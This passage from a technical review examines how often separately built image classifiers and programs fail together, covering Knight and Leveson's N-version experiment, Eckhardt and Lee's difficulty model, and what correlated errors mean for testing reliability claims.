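Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025), in *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, call the errors that a disagreement alarm misses "wrong agreement". They trained pairs of networks on separate parts of datasets of digits, everyday photographs and satellite images. Pairs that ended in the same loss basin made the same mistakes more often than pairs in different basins. These networks started from random weights, but networks fine-tuned from one checkpoint usually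 share a basin too, which is a reason to expect disagreement with a re-seeded copy to be a poor alarm.

A warning can also come from comparing models' features instead of their labels. For each image, *Great Models Think Alike* (2023) compared the most similar images according to a fine-tuned classifier with those according to a separate CLIP network. Little overlap between the two sets indicated a likely error. This measure generally identified errors better than the methods it was compared with, including on sketches and a newer set of ImageNet photographs. Many of the images with little overlap contained several objects.

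### Confident errors

Disagreement is most common when the networks are unsure. Gottschalk and colleagues measured how error correlation depends on confidence, using the pairs of small networks described in the previous section. For each test image, they added the entropies of the two predictions, which are low when the networks are confident. They sorted the images by this sum into eight equal groups and calculated φ within each group.

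| Group of images | Letters, same data and design | Letters, different data and design | CIFAR-10, same data and design | CIFAR-10, different data and design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (most confident) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| 6 | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| 7 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
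| 8 (least confident) | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.23 |

In the least confident group, φ ranged from 0.23 to 0.45 across all pairs trained without a diversity penalty. In the most confident group, it was close to 1. Taken at face value, this means that when one confident network is wrong, the other nearly always is too, so neither disagreement nor low confidence gives a warning.

The values near 1 may be unstable, because confident networks make few errors. Suppose both networks misclassify the same three images in a group of 8,000 and make no other errors. φ is then 1. One more error by either network would lower it to 0.87. If either network made no errors, φ would be undefined. Gottschalk and colleagues do not report how many errors each group contained.

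Sorting by confidence can also produce a high φ by itself. Two networks that are both very confident have usually chosen the same label. If their labels match on every image in a group, a single error is enough to make φ equal 1, and that error may be a wrong label in the test set. The joint failure rate in such a group can be very low even when φ is 1.

The figures for the less confident groups are probably more reliable, since those groups should contain most of the errors. Statistical tests rejected independence even in those groups.

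A mild penalty for repeating the other network's wrong answer lowered φ mainly on letters that the networks already classified with low confidence. φ fell from 0.44 to 0.07 in the least confident group but stayed at 0.96 or above in the more confident half of the images. On CIFAR-10, φ fell from 0.33 to 0.21 in the least confident group and from 1.0 to 0.89 in the most confident.

Networks can also agree confidently on an image that has no clear answer. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) compares agreement among models with agreement among the people who labelled the images. It highlights images that divided the people but that the models classified unanimously and confidently. An alarm based on low confidence or disagreement among the models would never flag these images for human review.

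### Why a measured correlation may not last

Developers usually measure error correlation on images similar to the classifiers' training images. Blur, bad weather, a new hospital or a new camera can change how often the classifiers fail and how much their failures overlap.

Fog, for example, can hide details that every classifier needs, making joint failures more common. But φ does not necessarily rise. When the share of blurred images doubled in the earlier example, the joint failure rate doubled while φ fell slightly.

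A shortcut, meaning a misleading feature that predicted the label in the training images, can also stop predicting it at a new hospital. *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift* (2022) analyses a simplified ensemble in which one network relies on such a feature and the other does not. If the feature is missing from the new images, the first network does no better than guessing, but the ensemble is about as accurate as the second network. If the feature goes with the opposite label, the first network is systematically wrong, and the ensemble's accuracy falls between those of the two networks.

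Rulers beside skin lesions could cause either problem. If a new hospital does not use rulers, a network that relies on them loses a clue. If the hospital photographs only benign lesions with a ruler, the same network may classify them as malignant. A disagreement alarm could catch this error if the second network did not rely on rulers. If both networks did, they would make the same mistake and the alarm would not go off, even if it had worked well at the first hospital.

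Gottschalk and colleagues therefore doubted that testing weakly correlated networks separately would be a workable way to show that a car is safe, because driving conditions change with time and place.

### Shared failures on altered and unfamiliar images

An ensemble can fail on images from a new source. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) tested detectors of AI-generated images on two collections. The ensemble classified 94.7% of the first collection correctly, but only 50% of the second. The best detector's AUC, the probability that it scores a random fake above a random genuine image, fell from 0.996 to 0.456, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. That detector did well on the first collection because it had been trained on fakes from a matching image generator.

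On the second collection, every detector's results were consistent with guessing, so combining them gave no visible protection. The collection had only 80 images, too few to rule out some remaining ability. The scores also do not show whether disagreement between the detectors would have been a useful warning, because detectors disagree often if they guess independently but not if they make the same mistake.

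*Modality Fault Lines* (2026) measured the overlap in failures more directly in 14 models that answer questions using several kinds of input, such as text and images. For each pair of models, it divided the number of examples that both failed by the number that at least one failed. This ratio averaged 0.17 on clean inputs, 0.42 when the text and images were corrupted, and 0.49 when three kinds of input were corrupted most strongly.

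The ratio rises with the error rate even if errors stay independent. For two models with independent errors and the same error rate p, it equals p/(2 − p), so an increase in p from 29% to 66% would alone raise it from 0.17 to 0.49. The models did fail together more often on corrupted inputs, but the ratio alone does not show that their errors became more correlated.

Errors that many models share may also be more likely to persist when the image is altered. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) compared models' answers on 500 images before and after altering them. In one group of tests, a model repeated its original wrong answer 61% of the time if at least three-quarters of the models from other families had also given it, and 27% of the time if at most a quarter had. In a more varied group, the figures were 19% and 6%. The comparison did not control for the models'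 confidence, which might explain both the agreement and the persistence. If the pattern holds for classifiers, checking an answer by slightly altering the image would work worst on the errors that a disagreement alarm also misses.

The kind and severity of the distortion also matter. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, compared errors on 65 combinations of distortion and severity, grouped by how difficult people found the images. With reduced contrast, and with a filter that keeps only fine detail, people's accuracy fell but error consistency between them rose slightly at first, because they were failing on the same images. When distortion made the images almost unrecognisable, their errors overlapped much less. Severity also changed which network designs made errors most like people's. The study compared networks with people, not with one another, but its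 results are a reason to measure overlap separately for each combination of distortion and severity.

In their medical study, Choi and colleagues used two collections of retinal photographs to train networks to outline the optic cup and disc, then tested them on a third collection. The correlations between different frozen encoders, 0.31 and 0.23, were therefore measured on images from a new source. They were the lowest of the five tasks, so a new source does not always lead to high correlation. But the researchers did not test the same networks on new photographs from the original sources, so the effect of changing the source is unknown.

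Images altered to mislead one network often mislead others too. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), images designed against four classifiers also led 17 others to disagree with people.

None of these studies reports φ for the same pair of fine-tuned image classifiers before and after a shift. A developer would have to measure it on labelled images from each new hospital, camera or type of weather.

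### The case for ensembles on shifted images

Ensembles could still be the best available protection against unfamiliar images. *Shifts* (2021), which introduced a data set for studying unfamiliar inputs, gives the usual argument that each member may rely on different misleading features, so combining members partly cancels the effects of those features, and disagreement among members signals uncertainty.

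Ovadia, Nado and colleagues provided the best-known evidence in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and tested them on each dataset's test images, altered with 16 kinds of distortion at five strengths each. They compared the accuracy and calibration of ensembles of ten re-seeded networks with those of single networks and several other methods.

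Every method became less accurate and less well calibrated as distortion increased. Ensembles remained the most accurate, and their calibration advantage was clearest under strong distortion. Temperature scaling worked well on ordinary images but much less well on heavily distorted ones. Five networks gave most of the benefit of larger ensembles.

The researchers also checked whether the ensembles did better simply because they contained more weights. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not improve its accuracy or calibration under medium or strong distortion.

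Developers can also choose ensemble members to handle a shift in the images. *Neural Ensemble Search for Uncertainty Estimation and Dataset Shift* (2020) selected networks with different architectures by testing combinations on distorted images. The resulting ensembles were also more robust to distortions not used in the selection.

### Whether a larger network would do as well

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, accepted that ensembles do better than their members on shifted images but questioned whether diversity is the reason. They began by splitting an ensemble's uncertainty into two parts:

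ensemble uncertainty = average uncertainty of the members + diversity.

A prediction's uncertainty here is 1 − Σpₖ², where pₖ is the probability given to category k. Suppose two networks give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 that a lesion is malignant. Their uncertainties are 0.18 and 0.42, with a mean of 0.30. The averaged prediction of 0.6 has an uncertainty of 0.48, which exceeds that mean by 0.18 because of the networks' diversity.

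The researchers tested ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet. Diversity was higher on shifted images, as others had found. But it was almost the same on ordinary and shifted images when the members were equally unsure on average. Diversity rose on shifted images because the individual members were less sure, and it added little information about whether an image was unfamiliar.

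They then compared accuracy on ordinary images with accuracy on shifted ones. For single networks, the first closely predicts the second, and the points fall near a straight line. Ensembles lay on the same line, including those that mixed architectures of similar accuracy. They would have been above it if diversity gave extra protection. These were standard ImageNet and CIFAR-10 networks, so the result may not extend to pairs with very different pre-training data, such as a ResNet-50 and CLIP.

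Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble of four small networks with one wider network that performed equally well. For each image, they calculated how much the ensemble and the wider network each improved on a single small network. The two sets of improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and 0.76 on a newly collected set, so the wider network helped mostly on the same images as the ensemble.

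This does not directly contradict the test by Ovadia and colleagues. They compared a network with a version that had twice as many filters, which may not have matched the ensemble even on ordinary images, whereas Abe and colleagues compared systems of equal performance. Abe and colleagues also acknowledged that it can be hard to train a single network that matches an ensemble, and that ensembling remains a dependable way to improve results.

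Neither study measured how often ensemble members fail together. An ensemble and a single large network with similar average performance are also not necessarily interchangeable in a safety design. With a single network, low-confidence cases can be sent to a person, but when the network is confidently wrong, there are no other members whose disagreement could reveal the error.

One of the 2022 study's researchers later helped find a practical use for a second network. In *Asymmetric Duos*, Zhou, Shelhamer and Pleiss (2025) paired a large pre-trained network with a much smaller one, fine-tuned each separately, and weighted their scores differently. The small network added only 10% to 20% to the computation. The pair was usually more accurate than the large network alone, including on a newer set of ImageNet photographs and on wildlife photographs from unfamiliar locations. It was also better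 at selective classification, in which a system answers only when it is confident enough.

The improvement did not come only from higher accuracy, since it also appeared in a test that kept the large network's labels and used the pair only to decide how far to trust them. Weighting mattered, because a plain average with a very small network could do worse than the large network alone. The main comparison was with the original large network, not with a single network improved to the same accuracy, so the results do not refute the 2022 argument. They do support using a second pre-trained network to provide warnings.

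### Warnings about a whole set of images

Disagreement can also indicate that a classifier is performing badly on images from a new source, even if disagreement misses many individual errors. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) found that when networks' accuracies on ordinary and shifted images fall along a line, the rates at which pairs of networks agree fall along nearly the same line. Measuring agreement doesn't require labels, so a developer can fit the line using unlabelled images from the new source.

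Suppose the fitted line is

agreement on new images = 1.2 × agreement on ordinary images − 0.30.

A classifier with 90% accuracy on ordinary images would then have a predicted accuracy of 78% on the new ones. The pattern held for many networks and kinds of shift, but the researchers did not claim that it always holds.

*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) applies the method to large pre-trained models and notes that the relationship between accuracies breaks down on some data sets, including Camelyon-WILDS, which contains tissue slides from different hospitals. Developers can check without labels whether the agreement rates fall along a line. If the rates do not, estimating accuracy at a new hospital requires labelled slides from that hospital.

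## Why separately built systems fail together

Engineers used disagreement between computer programs as an alarm long before they applied the idea to image classifiers. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) gives two examples. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the wing slats and flaps, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed by more than a set amount. In Gothenburg, railway signals turned red if two programs disagreed.

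In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from the same specification, and a system with three or more of these versions can follow the majority. Copies of one program would all contain the same mistakes. Engineers hoped that separate teams would make different mistakes, and many analyses were based on the assumption that the versions would fail independently.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

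To test this assumption, Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students used the same specification, and the researchers told them not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 tests before it could enter the experiment.

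The researchers then ran every version on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program. Six versions never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. If the versions had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They did so on 1,255, about ten times as many, and on two of those inputs eight versions failed.

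Versions written at different universities also failed on the same inputs, so the overlap did not come from students at the same university making the same mistakes. One version from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a version from California failed on all of them. If their failures had been independent, they would probably have shared none. The error correlation φ for this pair was only 0.59, because the Californian version also failed on 613 other inputs.

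Some joint failures happened because students made the same mistake. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by calculating the angle between them, which is 0 or 180 degrees when the points are in line. More than one student forgot one of these two cases. As a result, one student's program failed 231 times and another's failed 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did.

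However, the same mistake did not always cause joint failures. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, and rounding led to wrong answers in borderline cases. The mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each version, but only eight joint failures.

### Criticism and reply

Knight and Leveson concluded only that independence did not hold for this program, and said that the result might not extend to others. Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped develop N-version programming, and three of his former students objected that the experiment's development process was too casual, and argued that a stricter one would have removed most of the faults. In their own study of six versions, the 82 faults removed before acceptance testing included only one identical pair.

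In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson pointed out that the six-version study had counted identical faults but had not tested whether the versions failed independently. In their own experiment, faults that looked unrelated had also caused versions to fail together. A later NASA experiment, in which one of the critics took part, used a process much like the one the critics recommended. Its 20 versions, written at four universities, also did not fail independently.

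Another objection was that a voting system gives a wrong result only if several versions make similar errors, because different wrong outputs would not form a majority. Knight and Leveson replied that a system has also failed if it produces no answer when one is needed. The appropriate definition of failure depends on the system. An aircraft's flight controls need an answer immediately, whereas a skin-lesion classifier can refer the case to a doctor.

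The experiments on both sides used students, so they provide little evidence about professional teams. One participant in the 1986 experiment had more than ten years of professional experience, but the failures in that participant's version still overlapped with those in a version written by a student who had none.

### Whether imperfect diversity pays

Voting can help even when versions do not fail independently. Averaged over all 2,925 ways to choose three of the 27 versions, and calculated from the published counts, a majority of the three would have failed on about 37 of the million inputs, compared with 702 for a single version. If failures had been independent, the figure would have been about one. Voting would therefore have made failures about 19 times rarer, but they would still have been more than 30 times as common as with independent failures.

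In *Are N average software versions better than 1 good version?*, Hatton (1997) used the same data to ask whether a project should pay for several ordinary versions or one very good one. The published article, *N-version Design vs. One Good Version*, concludes that several versions are more reliable and cost-effective in the long run, especially where failure is expensive.

The averages support Hatton, but a developer has to rely on one system. Eight of the 27 versions failed less often than the average group of three, but a project that commissions one version cannot count on getting one of those eight. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (*Modelling software design diversity*, 2001) note that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single versions. They also found too little public data to tell whether spending the same effort on one version would have worked as well.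 Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted the communication that helps engineers catch mistakes in the requirements.

### A repetition with AI coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the 1986 experiment with AI-written programs in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the initial 200 tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent.

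Many of the programs made the same geometric mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they used the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger than necessary. Programs written by different agents and in different languages often failed on the same inputs.

Majority voting among three programs lowered the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of this reduction came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. The other 47 programs averaged 173 failures each.

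### Why difficulty makes failures coincide

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that versions of a program written entirely separately can fail together simply because some inputs are harder than others.

Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly built version fails on input x. "Randomly built" means drawn from all the versions that programmers might write for the task. If two versions are built independently, both fail on x with probability θ(x) × θ(x), or θ(x)². The overall probability of a joint failure is the average of this over the inputs the system receives:

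P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

The second step follows from the definition of variance. E[θ] is the failure rate of a single version, so E[θ]² is the rate at which two versions would fail together if their failures were independent. Var(θ) measures how much difficulty varies between inputs. It is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose θ is 0.5 on 2% of inputs and 0 on the rest. Each version then fails on 0.5 × 2% = 1% of inputs. Two versions fail together on 0.5² × 2% = 0.5% of inputs, 50 times the 0.01% expected if their failures were independent. The error correlation φ is 0.49.

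If θ were 0.01 on every input, each version would still fail 1% of the time, but both would fail on the same input only 0.01% of the time, because one version's failure would leave the other's chance of failing at 1%. When difficulty varies as in the first case, a failure means that the input is one of the hard 2%, so the other version's chance of failing rises from 1% to 50%.

The same reasoning applies to hardware. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, gives the example of two similar pumps in an emergency cooling system. If one fails to start, the conditions are probably harsh, so the other is more likely to fail too.

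Difficulty also limits what voting can achieve. Adding voters makes a wrong majority more likely on an input with θ above 0.5, and makes no difference when θ is exactly 0.5. In the example above, a majority vote would fail on 1% of inputs whether it used three versions or 101.

Voting works better when only a minority of versions fail on even the hardest inputs. Eckhardt and Lee considered a hypothetical case in which θ, the proportion of versions that fail on a given input, never exceeds 0.1 and a single version fails on 0.02% of inputs. The system needed 17 versions to bring its failure rate below one in a billion, whereas five would have been enough if failures were independent.

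These results are averages over all the versions that might be built. A particular pair could share every failure or none.

### Different development methods

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions built by different methods, such as different programming languages or testing procedures. Each method has its own difficulty for each input, θ_A(x) or θ_B(x). For one version from each method,

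P(both fail) = E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. It is negative if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, in which case the two versions fail together less often than independent ones would.

The table continues the earlier example. For each method, θ is 0.5 on 2% of inputs and 0 on the rest, but the two sets of hard inputs may differ.

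| Share of A's hard inputs that are also hard for B | Both versions fail | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.5% | 50 times as often |
| Half | 0.25% | 25 times as often |
| 2% | 0.01% | Equally often |
| None | 0% | Never |

Using different methods can greatly reduce joint failures and still leave them more common than they would be if the systems' errors were independent. In this example, joint failures would be rarer than under independence only if fewer than one in 50 of the inputs that are hard for A were also hard for B.

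Littlewood and Miller used data from two experiments to calculate the correlation between methods. Littlewood and colleagues report in their review that the correlation was positive in the Knight and Leveson data and negative in an experiment with deliberately inserted errors. They call the second case contrived and see no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real project.

The second method also has to produce reliable versions. If method B's versions are much less reliable than method A's, they may fail often even on the inputs that are hard for A's versions, and a mixed pair can then do worse than two versions built by method A. The edge and patch networks trained on ImageNet showed a similar trade-off, in that their errors were less correlated but they failed together more often.

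### Hard images

Researchers who studied the safety of neural networks at first paid little attention to common-cause failures, in which several components fail for the same reason. *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* (Zhang and Li, 2019) reviewed 83 studies published from 2011 to 2018, and none focused on preventing these failures.

In *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020) applied reliability theory to image classifiers, with camera images in place of program inputs. They warn that a hard input is likely to make both parts of a two-part system fail.

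For classifiers, θ(x) is the probability that a network produced by a given training procedure mislabels image x. It may be high because the image is too blurred to show details that any network would need, or because it shows a rare kind of lesion with few examples in the training set. If a test image has the wrong label, θ may be close to 1. The earlier example of 167 blurred images fits this model, with θ equal to 0.6 on those images and 0 on the rest. Difficulty baselines are meant to separate error overlap caused by differences in θ between images from overlap with other causes.

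Researchers can estimate how difficulty varies across images by testing many networks on the same ones. The results for the 13 ImageNet networks discussed earlier imply that both networks in a random pair are wrong on at least 21% of the images on average. If errors were independent and each network had the average error rate of 31%, both would be wrong on 9.6%.

Pre-training choices correspond to development methods. CLIP and a ResNet-50 each did better on different categories, and such differences can lower the covariance without making it negative. The different medical encoders that Choi and colleagues tested on polyps still failed together about twice as often as independence would predict, so images that were hard for one encoder tended to be hard for the other.

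### Networks that share a checkpoint

Eckhardt and Lee's formula assumes that versions are built independently. Two networks fine-tuned from the same checkpoint don't meet this assumption, because any weakness in the checkpoint can affect both.

The formula can be extended to cover this case. Let θ(x, c) be the probability that a network fine-tuned from checkpoint c mislabels image x, and let θ(x) be its average over the checkpoints a developer might have used. For two networks that share a randomly chosen checkpoint,

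P(both fail) = E[θ(x, c)²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ(x)) + E[Var(θ(x, c) | x)].

The last term is new. It measures how much an image's difficulty depends on the choice of checkpoint.

Suppose again that 2% of images are hard. For each hard image, half of the possible checkpoints discard a detail needed to classify it, so every network built from them gets it wrong. Every network built from the other half gets it right. θ(x) is still 0.5 on the hard images, and each network is still wrong on 1% of all images. Two networks from separately chosen checkpoints fail together on 0.5% of images, as before. But two networks from one checkpoint fail together on 1%, so the second gives no protection.

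Real checkpoints are unlikely to be this all-or-nothing, because fine-tuning can recover some details and different training runs can produce different errors. The example gives an upper limit on how much a shared checkpoint could add to joint failures when θ(x) is fixed.

Another approach is to treat fine-tuning from a single checkpoint as the development method. Networks trained from it with different random seeds are then built independently by that method, so the original formula applies. But θ now reflects the checkpoint's weaknesses, so an image that is hard for these networks may be easy for networks built from another checkpoint.

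Networks that start from separate checkpoints are not fully independent either, because they usually learn the target task from the same images and labels. This shared training set resembles the specification given to all the programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Knight and Leveson had corrected their specification after an earlier experiment and did not think it had caused the shared faults. But a training set can cause shared faults if its labels are consistently wrong.

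## What shared errors do to a reliability claim

A reliability claim sets a limit on how often a system fails, such as once in a million images. If two classifiers' errors were independent, a developer could support that claim with a few thousand test images instead of millions. A small correlation between the errors removes most of this reduction, and ruling out such a correlation takes millions of images.

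### When both classifiers fail

Let p be the error rate of each of two classifiers and ρ their error correlation, the same quantity as φ. Each error indicator has a variance of p(1 − p), and the covariance of the two is P(both wrong) − p². Since ρ is the covariance divided by the variance,

P(both wrong) = p² + ρp(1 − p) ≈ ρp + p² when p is small.

The table uses p = 0.001, or one error per thousand images.

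| Correlation ρ | Both wrong | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | Equally often |
| 0.01 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 11 times as often |
| 0.1 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | About 100 times as often |
| 0.5 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ | About 500 times as often |

The second classifier provides nearly its full benefit only if ρ is much smaller than p. Gottschalk and colleagues call a ρ of 0.01 extremely weak and say correlations that low are rare in nature. Most correlations measured between image networks are at least ten times higher.

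The digit classifiers that Doran and Reif tested show the effect at low error rates. Two of the convolutional classifiers made 42 and 39 errors on 10,000 images and shared at least 24 of them. The expected number of shared errors would be 0.16 if their errors were independent. Their error correlation was therefore at least 0.59.

The formula describes what engineers call a one-out-of-two system, which stays safe as long as at least one of its two classifiers is right. Examples are two filters that can each block an image, or a car that brakes if either of two networks detects a pedestrian. A program that must give a single diagnosis does not work this way, because someone or something has to decide which classifier to believe when they disagree.

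One-out-of-two systems also raise more false alarms. If each filter wrongly blocks 1% of harmless images, the pair blocks 2% minus the share that both block, so it blocks fewer harmless images when the filters' false alarms are correlated than when they are independent.

A majority vote of three classifiers fails when at least two are wrong (assuming that two wrong votes are enough to defeat the right answer). If every pair fails together at rate j, and all three fail together at rate t, the vote fails at rate

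3j − 2t.

With independent errors and p = 0.001, the vote's error rate is about 3 × 10⁻⁶, three times the rate for two filters. With ρ = 0.5, it ranges from 5 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.5 × 10⁻³, depending on t. At the upper end, the vote is wrong more often than a single classifier.

### The common-cause factor

Reliability engineers describe shared failures with a common-cause factor, β. They call each redundant part of a system, such as a pump or a classifier, a channel. In *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (2015), β is the probability that a failure affects all working channels once it affects one. For two classifiers with error rate p and error correlation ρ, the corresponding probability is ρ + (1 − ρ)p. This is almost equal to ρ when p is small, so if ρ is 0.5, then when one classifier is wrong, the other is wrong about half the time.

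In the simplest model, a share β of each channel's failures strikes every channel at once, and the rest are independent. For M channels,

P(all fail) ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]^M.

Adding channels shrinks only the second term. With p = 0.001 and β = 0.01, two channels fail together at a rate of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, and three or more fail together at a rate of about 1.0 × 10⁻⁵.

The correlation between pairs does not show whether the β model is right. Gottschalk and colleagues also considered three networks with a ρ of 0.01 between the first two. They assumed that the third network's errors had the same correlation with the joint failures of the first two. All three would then fail together at about a thousandth of the rate for one network, or 10⁻⁶ in this example. That is a tenth of the rate in the β model, although the first two networks are equally correlated in both cases. Real networks may be closer to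 the β model. The nine CLIP networks discussed earlier were all wrong on 47% of the images that the best of them misclassified.

Eckhardt and Lee's model implies that, for classifiers, β depends on how much the images vary in difficulty. It can therefore change when the system moves to a new hospital or city, even if its design stays the same.

### How much testing independence would save

A classifier with error rate p gets N test images right in a row with probability (1 − p)^N. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below a limit L, the developer needs enough images that a classifier at the limit would pass less than 5% of the time. This requires

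N ≥ −ln(0.05)/L ≈ 3.0/L.

For a limit of 10⁻⁶, that means about 3 million images without a failure, or about 4.7 million with one failure.

If errors were independent, each classifier would need an error rate of only 10⁻³, because 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶. The two claims split the 5% doubt equally, so the factor rises from 3.0 to 3.7, and each classifier needs about 3,700 images without an error. Even with separate test sets, the total is about 7,400 images, some 400 times fewer than the direct test needs.

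The next table gives the error rate each classifier would need for the pair to reach 10⁻⁶ if the developer knew the correlation.

| Known correlation ρ | Error rate needed | Error-free images per classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10⁻³ | 3,700 |
| 0.01 | 9.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 37,000 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 370,000 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.8 million |

These are minimum numbers, because a classifier has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. A classifier with an error rate of exactly 10⁻³ would pass the 3,700-image test only 2.5% of the time. An even chance of passing requires an error rate of about 1.9 × 10⁻⁴.

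### The calculation for driving

Gottschalk and colleagues estimated how many labelled camera frames it would take to show directly that a car's perception is safer than a human driver. German roads had 4.0 deaths per billion kilometres in 2019, or one per 250 million kilometres. Many of those killed did not cause the accident, so the researchers used ten times that distance as an upper estimate.

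| Step | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Distance per fatal accident | 250 million km | 2.5 billion km |
| One frame every 10 m or every 1 m | 25 billion frames | 2.5 trillion frames |
| Confidence of 95% or 99.99% | 75 billion | 23 trillion |
| 10 or 100 times safer than people | 750 billion | 2,300 trillion |
| Half or a tenth of the risk allowed for perception | 1.5 trillion | 23,000 trillion |

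Several of these factors are the researchers' assumptions, including the requirement that cars be 10 to 100 times safer than human drivers. Counting injuries instead of deaths would reduce the estimates about a hundredfold. Labelling the data would cost about €1.16 trillion even at the lowest estimate, a third of Germany's gross domestic product that year.

The calculation also assumes that a labelled frame can show whether a perception error would have been fatal, but many errors would last only one frame and harm nobody.

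The researchers then calculated that the 1.5 trillion frames would fall to 52 million if two networks failed independently and the car were safe whenever either was right. This figure mixes units, because the formula uses the probability of a fatal accident per kilometre but the result is in frames. Using the probability per frame gives a total of about 5.2 million frames for two separate test sets, so independence would reduce the testing required even more than the paper reports. Three independent networks would need only about 97,000 frames.

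A correlation (ρ) of 0.01 removes most of the reduction in data. Two networks would need at least 15 billion frames, or 37 billion with separate test sets and the stricter confidence level for each. The lowest correlations in the researchers' experiments would reduce the data needed by at most a factor of ten.

### Why the saving fails

Two classifiers with error rates of 10⁻³ would fail together at a rate of 10⁻⁶ if their errors were independent. An error correlation (ρ) of 0.001 would double that rate, so ρ must be well below 0.001 for the joint rate to come close to 10⁻⁶. A developer who tests each classifier on a few thousand images and wants to claim a joint rate near 10⁻⁶ would have to show separately that ρ is that small.

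Gottschalk and colleagues calculated how much data it takes to establish such a low correlation, using a method devised by the statistician Ronald Fisher. It transforms the measured correlation r into

Z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)],

which is approximately normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1/√(N − 3). In the best case, the measured correlation is exactly zero. The confidence interval then extends about z/√N to either side, where z depends on the confidence level. Requiring this to be no larger than the error rate of one network, √L, gives

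N ≈ z²/L.

The number of images needed grows in proportion to 1/L, as in the direct test. For L = 10⁻⁶ and 95% confidence, it is 3.8 million.

The details of this step are doubtful. The formula is for a two-sided interval, which needs a z² of 3.84 at 95% confidence and 15.1 at 99.99%, but the paper uses the one-sided values, 2.71 and 13.8. A one-sided test would be reasonable, since only a high correlation is a problem, and the difference is small.

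The normal approximation is a bigger problem when errors are rare. Two independent classifiers with error rates of 10⁻³ would share only about four errors in 3.8 million images. Such a small count does not follow a normal distribution, and about one test in 50 would contain no shared errors. The standard deviation formula is also accurate only when ρ is close to zero. If the true ρ were 0.01, the estimate would vary about 3.3 times as much as the formula implies.

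The same conclusion follows more simply without Fisher's method. The one-out-of-two system fails exactly when both classifiers fail. To show that this happens on fewer than one image in a million, the developer needs about 3 million images without a joint failure, which amounts to testing the whole system directly.

Testing the second classifier only on the first classifier's errors does not help either. The developer would have to show that the second classifier is wrong on fewer than one in a thousand of them, which takes about 3,000 errors. At an error rate of 10⁻³, the first classifier would need about 3 million images to make that many.

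The developer also cannot save much labelling by checking only the images on which the classifiers disagree. In a task with two categories, all joint failures are among the images on which both classifiers agree, which are nearly all the images.

### Testing the finished ensemble

The direct approach is to treat the ensemble as one classifier and count its errors. This works for any combination rule and requires no assumption about correlation, because the count already includes shared failures. If the ensemble makes no errors on 10,000 representative images, the developer can claim an error rate below 0.03% at 95% confidence.

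The claim applies only to the images the system receives. Zhao and colleagues define a network's failure rate as its average error over all possible images, weighted by how often each occurs in use. If night-time photographs are twice as common in use as in the test, the test gives the wrong rate.

One proposal for drawing more from a limited test is conservative Bayesian inference. An assessor states a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the error rate is below one in 10,000. The method then uses the complete set of beliefs that fits this statement and gives the most pessimistic result after the test. The assessor must still be able to justify the initial belief. The method also assumes that the network stays the same, the test images are independent of one another, and the conditions of use do not change.

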